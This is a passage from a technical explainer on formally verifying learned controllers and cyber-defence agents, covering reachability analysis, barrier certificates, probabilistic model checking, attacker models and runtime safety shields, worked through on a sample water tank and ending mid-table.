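To answer the closed-loop question, a program starts with a set of levels, calculates every level the tank could reach a minute later, and repeats. Suppose the tank starts between 2 and 3 metres. The policy's inflow is then between 0.2 and 0.6, and demand is between 0.3 and 0.5. If the program treats level and inflow as independent, the lowest possible next level is 2 + (0.2 − 0.5)/2 = 1.85 metres and the highest is 3 + (0.6 − 0.3)/2 = 3.15 metres. The range widens every minute and crosses both safety limits at the fifth step.

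That alarm is false. The calculation for the highest level combined a level of 3 metres with an inflow of 0.6, which the policy orders only at 2 metres. Putting the policy into the tank's equation removes such impossible combinations:

h′ = h + (1.4 − 0.4h − d)/2 = 0.8h + 0.7 − d/2

Here h′ is the level after one minute. The lowest value is now 0.8 × 2 + 0.7 − 0.25 = 2.05 metres and the highest is 0.8 × 3 + 0.7 − 0.15 = 2.95 metres.

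| Minute | Level and inflow treated as independent | Dependence kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 to 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.85 to 3.15 | 2.05 to 2.95 |
| 2 | 1.67 to 3.33 | 2.09 to 2.91 |
| 3 | 1.45 to 3.55 | 2.12 to 2.88 |
| 4 | 1.20 to 3.81 | 2.15 to 2.85 |
| 5 | 0.95 to 4.11 | 2.17 to 2.83 |

Checking one step is enough for a permanent guarantee, because every level between 2 and 3 metres leads to another level in that range a minute later, and the same argument applies to every later minute. A set with this property is called an inductive invariant. The calculation also shows the margin, since the argument still holds if demand varies between 0.2 and 0.6.

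The policy is safe from a much wider range of starting levels. From 1 to 3.5 metres, the neuron is active and the next level lies between 1.25 and 3.35 metres. From 3.5 to 4 metres, the valve is shut and the next level lies between 3.25 and 3.85 metres. No safe level leads to an unsafe one, so the policy meets the tank's first requirement, that the level always stays between 1 and 4 metres.

The policy does not meet the second requirement, which is that a level below 1.5 metres must return to 2 metres within five minutes. Starting from 1 metre at the highest demand, the level rises to 1.25, 1.45, 1.61, 1.74 and 1.84 metres over the first five minutes. It takes eight minutes to pass 2 metres because the policy reduces the inflow as the tank fills. Each requirement therefore needs its own proof, even for a single neuron and a single tank.

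The policy can also prevent the defending agent from restarting the PLC. If demand stays at 0.5, the level settles at 2.25 metres, exactly the minimum for a restart. If the engineers raise that minimum to 2.5 metres to allow for old readings, the agent cannot restart the PLC during a long spell of high demand. A provably safe controller can therefore still block one of the plant's defences, so the engineers need to analyse the two agents together.

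All these results assume that the PLC is running, the valve moves as commanded and the level reading is correct. If an intruder freezes the reading at 2.8 metres, the policy holds the inflow at 0.28 and the tank slowly drains.

### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

Engineers can also prove safety without following the process step by step. They look for a function that acts as a certificate, meaning that anyone can confirm the proof by checking a few inequalities. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state x that satisfies three of them:

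B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

B(x′) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0, for every possible next state x′

The process starts where B is zero or negative, and no step can make B positive, so the process never reaches an unsafe state. For the tank, B(h) = (h − 2.5)² − 0.25 works. It is zero or negative from 2 to 3 metres and greater than 2 at every unsafe level. If the level is between 2 and 3 metres, the next level is within 0.45 metres of 2.5 metres, so B is then at most 0.45² − 0.25 = −0.0475.

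A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target state x*. Its inequalities are

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else

V(x′) < V(x) for every state except x*

If the tank's demand stays at 0.4, the target is 2.5 metres and V(h) = (h − 2.5)² works. While the neuron is active, the level's distance from the target shrinks by 20% each minute, so V falls by 36%. V also falls above 3.5 metres, where the valve is shut. If demand varies between 0.3 and 0.5, V still falls whenever the level is more than 0.25 metres from the target, so the level moves towards the band between 2.25 and 2.75 metres.

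Researchers can rarely guess a suitable formula for a process with many variables, so they train a second neural network to act as the certificate. The training program picks sample states and adjusts the network wherever an inequality fails. Satisfying the inequalities at the samples doesn't prove that they hold at the states in between, so a verifier then searches the whole region for a state that breaks one. If it finds such a state, the program adds it to the samples and trains the network again. If the verifier proves that none exists, the certificate is valid regardless of how the network was trained.

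This approach reduces a question about unlimited time to a question about one step, which branch-and-bound tools can handle. The problems they handle are small, however. In the VNN-COMP 2026 collection, the certificate networks for control systems have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs, and a separate set of Lyapunov problems uses a network with 275 parameters. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, survey learned certificates and the step-by-step calculation of reachable sets. The main drawback of certificates is that they are often hard to find, as Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. Failing to find one does not show that the controller is unsafe.

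### What the best tools can prove

The most direct evidence about closed-loop proofs comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison in which research groups run their tools on the same problems and hardware. In the 2026 edition, Sasaki and colleagues report on four tools and 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark specifies a physical system, one or more trained controllers, a set of starting states and a requirement. No controller has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs.

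The tools differ mainly in how they track dependence. CORA represents sets of states with polynomial zonotopes, which are shapes described by polynomials. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval that covers its error. The table shows some of their results.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
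| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Airplane staying level | Violation found, 7 s | Violation found, 6 s | Violation found, 2 s |
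| Pole balanced on a cart | Proved for a smaller start set, 227 s | Unknown | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

"Unknown" means the calculated set was too wide to settle the question. In the docking problem, simulated flights looked stable while CORA's calculated set grew far too wide, much as the tank's did when the program ignored dependence. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement itself, which limits the spacecraft's speed with a nonlinear formula involving its distance from the target. The cart is hard to verify because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds of operation take 500 passes through the network, and each pass can add a little error.

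Safety is easier to prove for a smaller set of starting states. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor for the full set but succeeded when each starting range was a hundredth as wide. CROWN-Reach verified the full set by dividing it into 1,024 parts, which took almost an hour. For a plant, it may be reasonable to prove safety only for normal operation and leave start-up to a conventional controller.

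Training made an even larger difference. Both robot controllers are the same size and learned by reinforcement learning, but one trained on sets of uncertain states rather than single points. CORA verified that controller about 180 times faster than the other. A team that expects to need a proof should therefore plan for it before training the agent.

The competition also shows that a verification result can depend on how the tool models the controller. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, but the benchmark holds each output fixed until the next reading. On a single pendulum, immrax reported a violation, while the other three tools proved the requirement. A PLC also reads and writes in cycles, so a proof for a plant has to use the PLC's real timing.

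In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the requirement covers every acceleration the pilot may choose. The tools instead checked simplified versions in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together, so a "verified" result on this benchmark applies only to those fixed strategies.

The returning tools proved essentially the same cases in 2026 as in 2025. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. None of the benchmarks is an industrial process. A single tank would be easier to verify than most of them, but a refinery unit has far more variables than any.

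### Working backwards

Akinwande and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation needed with FABRIC, which combines the usual forward calculation with one that runs backwards from the unsafe states. The backward calculation finds all the states from which the process might become unsafe within a few steps. If the forward set avoids the unsafe states at every step and ends entirely outside the backward set, the process is safe for the whole period. In a 50-step problem, FABRIC runs 47 steps forwards and 3 backwards.

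A proof that a process avoids danger can use a backward set that is too large but not one that is too small, because leaving out a dangerous state would invalidate the proof. A proof that a process reaches a goal can use a set that is too small but not one that is too large, because every state in the set must lead to the goal. FABRIC calculates several steps at once where it can, because enclosing the states in a simple box after every step would discard the relations between variables. Losing those relations caused the tank's false alarm.

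The benefit depends on the problem. For the largest networks, the table compares forward analysis, which checks both kinds of requirement in one run, with FABRIC, which needs a separate run for each.

| Benchmark | Forward analysis only | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3 s | 17 s | 9 s |
| Simple car model | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
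| Rotating rigid body | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

For the car, the two FABRIC runs together take 794 seconds, a little over a quarter of the time for forward analysis alone. For the other two problems, the two runs together take longer than forward analysis alone.

Some controllers solve an optimisation problem at every step instead of using a trained policy. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) extends reachability analysis to controllers that do this by gradient descent, treating each round of the optimisation as a further step of the system. The calculations grow quickly, and in the paper's cart-and-pole example the formula for a single gradient has more than 31,000 terms in its numerator.

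### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, engineers could retrain the controller, but the new one may fail somewhere else. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a more targeted method called ReachECO. It works with controllers that divide the state space into cells and assign each cell a fixed action, so changing the action in one cell leaves the others unchanged.

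The program calculates the reachable set forwards until part of it could enter an unsafe state. It then searches for a different action that leads to safety. If none exists, the mistake must have happened earlier, so the program goes back a step and searches for an action that keeps the process safe for one step longer. It continues until it finds a consistent set of changes or runs out of options.

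The tank rarely needs this backtracking, because shutting the valve always stops the rise. If the valve took a minute to close, however, a level of 3.8 metres with the valve fully open would be a lost position, because at low demand the level would reach 4.15 metres before the command took effect. The repair would then have to change the action taken when the tank level was lower. Engineers can shorten the repair by giving the program the lost positions they already know. In a car-following test, this reduced the average repair time from 163 seconds to 3.

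In the same test on a larger range of distances, the program repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time, in about 19 seconds each when given only the set of unsafe states. Their average reward also rose from 2,434 to 3,861. After a competing method retrained the controllers for another 200,000 steps, each was still unsafe in at least one test run. On the docking problem, ReachECO proved three repaired controllers safe until docking. These were different controllers from the one the ARCH-COMP tools fail on, so the competition problem remains unsolved.

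In a third example, a car has to avoid an obstacle. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability calculation found a possible violation after three steps. The repair took 42 seconds and only had to change 39 cells to obtain a proof. The simulated runs had almost never entered several of these cells. Kresse and colleagues point out that such cells may hold rare failures that testing missed, or may only look dangerous because the calculated set is too wide.

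ReachECO has so far worked only on systems with few variables, and the search takes a lot of computation when the effects of a mistake appear many steps later. A plant that cannot get a proof in advance can still check each action before carrying it out.

### A grid defender described as formally verified

The difference between the network question and the closed-loop question matters when judging published claims. Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, trained an agent to protect simulated power grids from attacks that manipulate demand, falsify measurements or open circuit breakers. They describe the agent as formally verified and report that verification took 20 minutes.

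The agent observes the frequency of each generator, the power flowing through the lines and the output of attack detectors. It can disconnect customers, open lines and reduce generation. The grid should run between 59.5 and 60.5 hertz, and frequencies below 58 or above 62 hertz may damage customers' equipment. In one simulated attack on a model of the New England grid, conventional protection shut down all generation after 2.5 seconds, too late to keep the frequency below 62 hertz. The agent cut 15 per cent of generation after 1.1 seconds, and the frequency returned to its normal range.

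To verify the agent, Maiti and Dey represent its possible observations as a star set, with frequencies up to 80 hertz. They pass the set through the network layer by layer, splitting it at undecided neurons. At the last layer, the algorithm checks whether the output set overlaps the unsafe set, which they define as frequencies outside 58 to 62 hertz.

However, the paper defines the network's outputs as actions, namely signals to circuit breakers and changes in generator power, rather than frequencies. The resulting frequency depends on the grid, which the algorithm does not model, and the paper gives no formula for converting the outputs into frequencies.

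The same check gives wrong results on the sample tank. For levels from 2 to 3 metres, the one-neuron policy outputs inflows from 0.2 to 0.6. This policy is provably safe, but it would fail the check because its outputs are all below the safe level range of 1 to 4 metres. A policy that always outputs 1 would pass because 1 is within that range, even though it keeps the valve fully open until the tank overflows.

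Maiti and Dey first checked the normal range of 59.5 to 60.5 hertz, which the agent had learned to maintain, and the algorithm could produce counterexamples. They then widened the range to 58 to 62 hertz and found none. They justify the wider range by the aim of preventing damage to equipment, which is a legitimate requirement. But if the numbers under test are not frequencies, the result for the wider range does not prove that this requirement is met either.

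If the program worked as described, the network's outputs stay outside a certain set of numbers for a certain set of observations. This result covers only the network and does not show that the grid's frequency stays between 58 and 62 hertz during an attack. The evidence for that comes from simulated attacks, in which the agent did better than conventional protection. It also kept deviations below 2 hertz when the researchers put errors into the grid model. These tests are useful, but training covered only one type of attack at a time, and Maiti and Dey acknowledge that the agent may do worse against several types at once.

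A closed-loop proof would need equations for how the frequency responds to breakers, generators, demand and the conventional protection that remains in place. It would also need limits on what an attacker can alter, such as the share of demand or the number of measurements. The model would have to include the attack detectors, because they estimate the grid's state from past measurements and the agent acts on their output. The program would then follow the whole system from one decision to the next and check whether the frequency stays within its limits, including between decisions.

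Such a proof would be much harder than the problems in ARCH-COMP. Maiti and Dey's detectors track 19 variables for each generator, and the New England model has ten generators, so it has 190 variables before counting the lines and loads. The largest ARCH-COMP systems have 12. The agent also acts every 0.01 seconds, so a proof would have to cover 300 steps just to span the three seconds in which the simulated attack pushed the frequency past the damage limit. A simplified grid model with a few variables might make a proof feasible, but the researchers would have to show that the simplification covers everything the full grid can do.

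## Calculate how often a defending agent will fail

The proofs for the tank depend on fixed limits, such as those on demand. A network under attack has few such limits. A computer is either clean or compromised, and an intruder who keeps trying will probably get in eventually. Almost any defending agent would therefore fail a requirement that no intruder ever reaches the tank. An engineer can still calculate how likely an intruder is to reach the tank within a given time, or how long it takes on average.

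### From a policy to a Markov chain

The calculation starts with a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP without the hidden part. It lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state. While the agent's choices remain open, the model gives no single failure rate. Once an engineer fixes the policy, the model becomes a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one:

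P(s, s′) = Σ π(d | s) × T(s′ | s, d)

Here π(d | s) is the probability that the policy takes action d in state s, and the sum runs over all the actions.

This calculation covers one supervisory machine and uses the invented packet figures from the belief example, in which a burst occurs in 60 per cent of steps on a compromised machine and 20 per cent on a clean one. The policy resets the machine whenever it detects a burst. A clean machine has a 0.02 probability of being compromised in each 30-second step, whatever the agent does. The agent resets a compromised machine with probability 0.6 in each step. If it doesn't, the intruder has a one in four chance of tampering with the tank, so the probability of tampering is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The machine stays compromised with the remaining probability of 0.3.

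Let C be the expected number of steps until tampering if the machine starts clean, and X the number if it starts compromised. Then

C = 1 + 0.98C + 0.02X

X = 1 + 0.6C + 0.3X

The first equation gives C = 50 + X. Putting that into the second gives X = 310 and C = 360, so tampering occurs after three hours on average. One intrusion in seven ends in tampering, because 0.1/(0.6 + 0.1) = 1/7.

An agent can fail earlier than average. The probability of tampering within 100 steps, the length of one of Le and Stadler's episodes, is already 24 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing one figure.

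| Change | Expected time to tampering | Probability within 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 steps (3 h) | 24% |
| Bursts reveal a compromised machine in 80% of steps | 870 steps (7 h 15 min) | 11% |
| An undisturbed intruder tampers half as often | 670 steps (5 h 35 min) | 14% |
| Break-ins are half as frequent | 710 steps (5 h 55 min) | 13% |

Better detection helps most, because it removes intruders sooner and gives them fewer undisturbed steps. No single change is enough if attacks last 50 minutes and the agent has to stop nine in ten of them, as the tank's risk calculation assumed. Better detection combined with half as many break-ins lowers the probability of failure to about 6 per cent.

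The same chain shows how much disruption the agent causes. On average, the machine is clean for 350 of the 360 steps, and a fifth of those steps have a burst, so the agent makes about 70 needless resets in three hours.

### What a model checker computes

Programs called probabilistic model checkers solve such equations for much larger chains. The best known are PRISM and Storm, and Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, describe how Storm accepts models written in PRISM's language. If 0 stands for clean, 1 for compromised and 2 for tampered with, the rule for a compromised machine is

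`[] s=1 -> 0.6:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=2) + 0.3:(s'=1);`

The query `P=? [ F<=100 s=2 ]` returns the probability of tampering within 100 steps. Without the time limit, the probability is 1 however good the agent is, as long as every intrusion has some chance of success. Security queries therefore usually need a deadline or an expected time. An "until" query gives the probability that one condition holds until another comes true, for example that the operators keep a working display until the intruder is gone. Gross (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that Storm computes these probabilities on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, whereas simulation estimates them from a sample.

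Checking a neural policy also requires running the network to find its action in each state. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies a tool of the same name to a policy that schedules repairs for three bridges over 20 years. The tool runs the network on the starting state, adds only the states that the chosen action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The full model has 156,579 states, but checking for bridge failure required only 27,856 of them. The tool took 51 seconds to compute a 3.55 per cent probability that a bridge fails, compared with zero for the best possible policy. The deterioration rates were artificial, so the figure does not apply to any real bridge. The network has four layers of 512 neurons, which makes it larger than any controller in ARCH-COMP, but its size matters little here because COOL-MC uses only its output in each state.

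The tool can also reveal flaws in what a policy has learned. When Gross changed the policy's date input so that every year looked like one of the last four, the failure probability rose to 7.5 per cent. The policy had apparently learned to neglect repairs near the end of an episode, because failures after the episode ends don't count. A defending agent that can see the step number could learn the same flaw.

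The result is only as good as the probabilities in the model. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, survey 25 years of applications, including a study in which ABB researchers estimated the reliability of an industrial control system with more than 100 components. Component failures leave records that engineers can count, but there are few comparable records of intruders. One remedy is parametric model checking, which leaves the probabilities as symbols. For the machine above, the expected time is

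(p + r + t)/(p × t)

where p, r and t are the probabilities of compromise, reset and tampering. If all the engineers know is that p lies between 0.01 and 0.03, the expected time lies between 243 and 710 steps, or about two to six hours.

### When the policy has a memory

Le and Stadler's two-tank network has 7,500 states, which is few for a model checker; Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention Bluetooth models with more than 10 billion. But the best agent for the two-tank network acts on a belief, which depends on everything it has observed, so the checker must track each combination of true state and belief.

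The chain needs more states if the agent remembers even one fact about earlier steps. Suppose the agent resets the machine only after bursts in two successive steps. The clean and compromised states then each split in two, according to whether the previous step had a burst. In this larger chain, the expected time to tampering falls from three hours to 55 minutes, or 110 steps, but needless resets drop from one every two and a half minutes to one every 15 minutes.

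With 500 guesses spread over five states, the belief about a single machine can take about 2.7 billion values, and the beliefs about three machines and two tanks can combine in about 5 × 10³³ ways. Many of these combinations never occur, but the rest are still far too many to list. COOL-MC accepts only memoryless policies with discrete states and actions.

Abstraction can get around this by grouping similar beliefs, for instance by rounding each probability to low, medium or high. If the agent itself stores only the rounded belief and updates from it, the computed probability applies to the agent as built, but if only the checker's model is rounded, the result describes a slightly different agent. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its guarantees cover a simplified model and not the underlying physical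 and computer systems.

Coarser information does not necessarily make an agent worse. When Gross reduced the condition of one bridge from ten grades to three, the failure probability hardly changed. In one CAGE-2 scenario, *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) reports an average cost of 61.72 for a policy computed on grouped beliefs, compared with 326 for PPO with a particle filter. More detailed models also take more computation, as Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) point out in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*. They wrote a formal model of CAGE-2 from its source code and had to decide how much of the code to represent.

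Another option is to give the agent a short, fixed memory. If it reacts only to the latest packet counts, the checker can average its actions over the counts that each state produces, and the chain keeps its 7,500 states. If it uses the last four readings, each state must also include the three earlier ones, which makes about three trillion states even if each of the six counts is recorded only as low, medium or high. A short memory also weakens the defence, as it did for Le and Stadler's raw-count agents.

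Statistical model checking avoids the large chain by simulating episodes and counting failures, so it works with any kind of memory. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to run

n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

episodes. For a margin of one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, that is about 18,400 episodes, roughly a third of what Le and Stadler simulated in an hour of training. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the method works particularly well when the model leaves no choices open and the question covers a limited time. It works poorly for rare events, since a margin of one percentage point is useless if the true probability is 1 in 10,000. Nor does plain sampling find the worst thing an attacker could choose to do.

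### An attacker who chooses

All the probabilities so far are for an attacker whose behaviour is fixed. Suppose instead that the intruder on the compromised machine can also work quietly, so that bursts are no more common than on a clean machine. The agent then resets the machine in only 20 per cent of steps. Working quietly is slower, so the intruder's chance of tampering in an undisturbed step halves to one in eight. The probability of tampering per step is 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1, the same as before, but the intruder now stays much longer, so the expected time to tampering falls from 360 steps to 160, or 80 minutes.

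A model checker can make this comparison for every state at once. The engineer fixes the defending agent's policy and leaves the attacker's choices open, which gives an MDP in which the attacker makes the decisions. The checker then finds the attacker's best strategy. In this example, no intruder limited to the noisy and quiet methods can average fewer than 160 steps, even by switching between them. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an early use of this idea that found unexpected sequences of commands for discovering bank customers' PINs.

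If the defender's policy is also left open, the model becomes a stochastic game. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM that builds the whole game and computes strategies for the players. Standard versions assume that both sides see the full state. For a fixed defender, this assumption gives a valid but pessimistic bound, because a real intruder knows less than the modelled attacker. But a strategy computed for a defender that sees the full state may not work in a plant where the agent sees only packet counts.

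Testing only against fixed attackers can make a defender look much safer than it is. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) tested two strong CAGE-2 defenders, KEEP and the competition winner, CardiffUni. Neither let the two standard scripted attackers disrupt the operational server. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defender and measured the share of time steps in which the server was disrupted.

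| Attacker | CardiffUni | KEEP | KEEP after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scripted attackers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained, same actions | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained, can also flood machines with traffic | 61% | 43% | 0% |
| Trained, can also use a stealthy exploit | 72% | 71% | 8% |
| Trained, can do both | 67% | 63% | 0% |

A Markov chain built around the scripted attackers would have given both defenders an almost perfect result. The second row shows that leaving the attacker's choices open can reveal weaknesses this would miss. The rows below it show a limit of worst-case analysis. A bound covers only the actions in the model, and KEEP failed when the attacker gained new ones. Retraining restored most of KEEP's protection but slightly worsened its scores against the old attackers. A model checker's bound limits how badly a defender can do within the model, whereas tests with trained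 attackers show only that it can do at least as badly as it did in those tests.

### Policies that people can read

A policy with a visible structure, such as the behaviour trees common in robotics, is easier to check than a single large network. At every step, or tick, the program works through the tree's branches from the top. A sequence runs its children in order until one fails, and a selector runs them until one succeeds. The leaves check conditions or carry out actions. For the water works, a sequence might contain three leaves: "corruption is likely", "the level is at least 2.25 metres" and "restart the PLC". If the second check fails, the sequence stops before the restart.

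*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates behaviour trees for an ordinary model checker, which either confirms a requirement or returns a counterexample. The tool treats each tick as one transition, however many leaves the tick visits. On a tree with 2,055 nodes, it checked one type of requirement in about two seconds. A version with a separate transition for each node had already exceeded the five-minute limit at 519 nodes.

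The tool found a fault in a tree that other researchers had published for a drone. The tree stored which branch it was running and resumed there, skipping the battery check, so the drone could fail to land when its battery was critically low. A defending agent could similarly resume a half-finished response without rechecking the water level.

Trees can also have neural networks as leaves. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks to steer a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. One chose the correct action for all of its training data and the other for 99.95 per cent. Neither ever hit an obstacle, but the less accurate one could stop and never reach its goal. In a different task, Gross found that a repair raised a policy's agreement with the best actions to 98.4 per cent but made the policy violate its safety requirement. High accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for checking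 the closed loop.

BehaVerify listed the drone network's output for all 10,000 possible inputs, so the amount of computation depends on the number of inputs, not the size of the network. Using packet counts or exact beliefs as inputs would make that list far too long. The tool also gives yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) shows how to turn the tree into a Markov chain and calculate the tree's overall chance of success if the success rate of each leaf is known.

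The evidence on performance is limited but encouraging. *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2024) presents a behaviour-tree defender for CAGE-2. It did slightly worse than CardiffUni against attackers that kept to one strategy, but better when the attacker switched strategy partway through, scoring −19.56 to CardiffUni's −32.03. Most of that gain probably comes from a component that detects the switch, which CardiffUni lacks, rather than from the tree. The tree's leaves include two PPO policies and a third network that identifies the attacker's strategy, so an engineer can see when the agent changes its approach but not why it picks a particular machine to restore. A short list of hand-written rules, like the one tested in IPMSRL, avoids that problem.

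## Check each action before it is carried out

Verifying the whole closed loop may be infeasible, and a computed failure rate holds only for the modelled attacker. Engineers can instead place a small component, which researchers call a shield or safety filter, between the policy and the plant to pass on or replace each proposed action. They then have to verify only this component. The proof does not assume that the policy chooses well, so the policy can be any size and the proof still holds after retraining. A shield resembles the action mask used in training, but it runs separately from the policy.

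### A shield for the tank

For the sample tank, the next level must be at most 4 metres even at the lowest demand, and at least 1 metre even at the highest:

h + (u − 0.3)/2 ≤ 4 and h + (u − 0.5)/2 ≥ 1

Solving for the inflow gives the range that the shield can permit:

2.5 − 2h ≤ u ≤ 8.3 − 2h

At 3.9 metres, the upper limit on inflow is 8.3 − 7.8 = 0.5. If the policy proposes 0.8, the shield sends 0.5 to the valve, and the level rises to 4 metres at most. Between 1.25 and 3.65 metres, the shield permits any inflow from 0 to 1. The bold policy that overflowed the tank once in ten weeks could stay in service with this shield, which would cut the inflow in the last minute before the tank would otherwise overflow.

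### When the valve responds a minute late

Now suppose that each command takes effect one minute after the PLC sends it. If the level is 3.8 metres and the last command was 1, the valve stays fully open for the next minute. At low demand the level then reaches 4.15 metres, and neither the policy nor the shield can prevent it. The one-step shield can allow the tank to reach this state. At 3.45 metres with the valve open, it permits another command of 1, and a minute later the level is 3.8 metres with a last command of 1.

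A better shield keeps the process inside a controlled invariant set. From every state in such a set, at least one action keeps the next state in the set, whatever the disturbance. The largest such set within the safety limits contains exactly the states from which the process can always be kept safe. A program can find this set by starting with all the safe states and repeatedly removing those from which no action is guaranteed to lead to a remaining state, until no more can be removed.

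With the slow valve, a state is a pair made up of the level h and the last command p. The first round removes the pairs in which p alone can push the level past a limit, which leaves

2.5 − 2h ≤ p ≤ 8.3 − 2h

The second round removes nothing, so this set is final. At 3.8 metres, it includes only states whose last command was at most 0.7. To stay in the set, the new command u must satisfy u ≤ 8.6 − 2h − p, with a matching lower limit. At 3.45 metres with the valve open, the new command can therefore be at most 0.7, and the tank never reaches the lost position.

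*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) makes the same point for delays in general. A shield that reacts only to the latest reading is not enough, so the method also gives it the actions still on their way. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when an action would leave the largest controlled invariant set. Computing that set is often impractical for a plant with many variables, so engineers have to use a smaller one.

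### Four ways to build the check

The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller to fall back on, and a monitor that chooses between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the design to engineers who wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them during operation. The monitor switches to the safe controller when the high-performance controller's actions may lead to danger and, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes, switches back once the system is safe and stable. If it switches back too early, the system can alternate repeatedly between the two controllers.

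The policy u = max(0, 1.4 − 0.4h) would suit the tank as a fallback, because the earlier proof covers every level from 1 to 4 metres. If engineers had proved it only from 2 to 3 metres, the monitor would have to keep the level in that range. The learned controller could then order at most 0.5 at 2.9 metres and could store little water at night. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) identifies this restriction as the main limit of Simplex. Its method switches between several fallback controllers, which widens the range in which the unproved controller can work.

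A shield computed in advance, like the one for the slow valve, stores the permitted actions for each state. It suits decisions with few options, such as whether to reset a machine.

The third form uses a control barrier function b(x), which is zero or positive in safe states (the opposite sign to the barrier certificates described earlier). Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, give the condition as

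db/dt + α(b(x)) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the limit, b may fall quickly, but at the limit it may not fall at all. For a process that moves in one-minute steps, a common version is

b(x′) ≥ (1 − γ) × b(x)

with γ above 0 and at most 1. The filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the inequality. For the tank's upper limit, b = 4 − h, and the inflow must satisfy u ≤ 0.3 + 2γ(4 − h).

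| Level | Highest inflow, γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3.5 m | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3.9 m | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| 4.0 m | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With γ = 1, the filter is the same as the one-step shield. A smaller γ slows the approach to the limit, which also gives the operator more time to respond. If the alarm sounds at 3.5 metres and γ is 0.2, the level is still 5 centimetres below the limit ten minutes later, even if the policy asks for full inflow throughout. Without the filter, the operator would have less than a minute and a half.

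At every step, a predictive filter looks for a plan that stays within the limits for several steps ahead. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) explains why the plan must also end in a controlled invariant set. Without that condition, a ship could follow a safe ten-second plan that ends just in front of a rock. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) uses a statistical model of the process, so its guarantee is a probability that depends on the model's accuracy.

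Model predictive shielding is a simpler version. It simulates the proposed action for one step and the fallback controller after that. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in a known safe region, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

Suppose the tank's fallback must return the level to between 2 and 3 metres within five minutes. At low demand, this takes longer than five minutes if the level starts above 3.5 metres, so the filter rejects any action that could raise the level above 3.5 metres. Allowing eight minutes raises this ceiling to about 3.96 metres. A plan to fill the tank to 3.8 metres and hold it there would never break a limit, but the five-minute filter would block it.

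Kim and colleagues explain that such filters block too many actions because they evaluate the fallback's path instead of the policy's own. A related method, gatekeeper, searches for the latest moment at which the fallback could still take over safely. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every case where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in other cases.

| Form | What engineers need first | Where it fits |
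|---|---|---|
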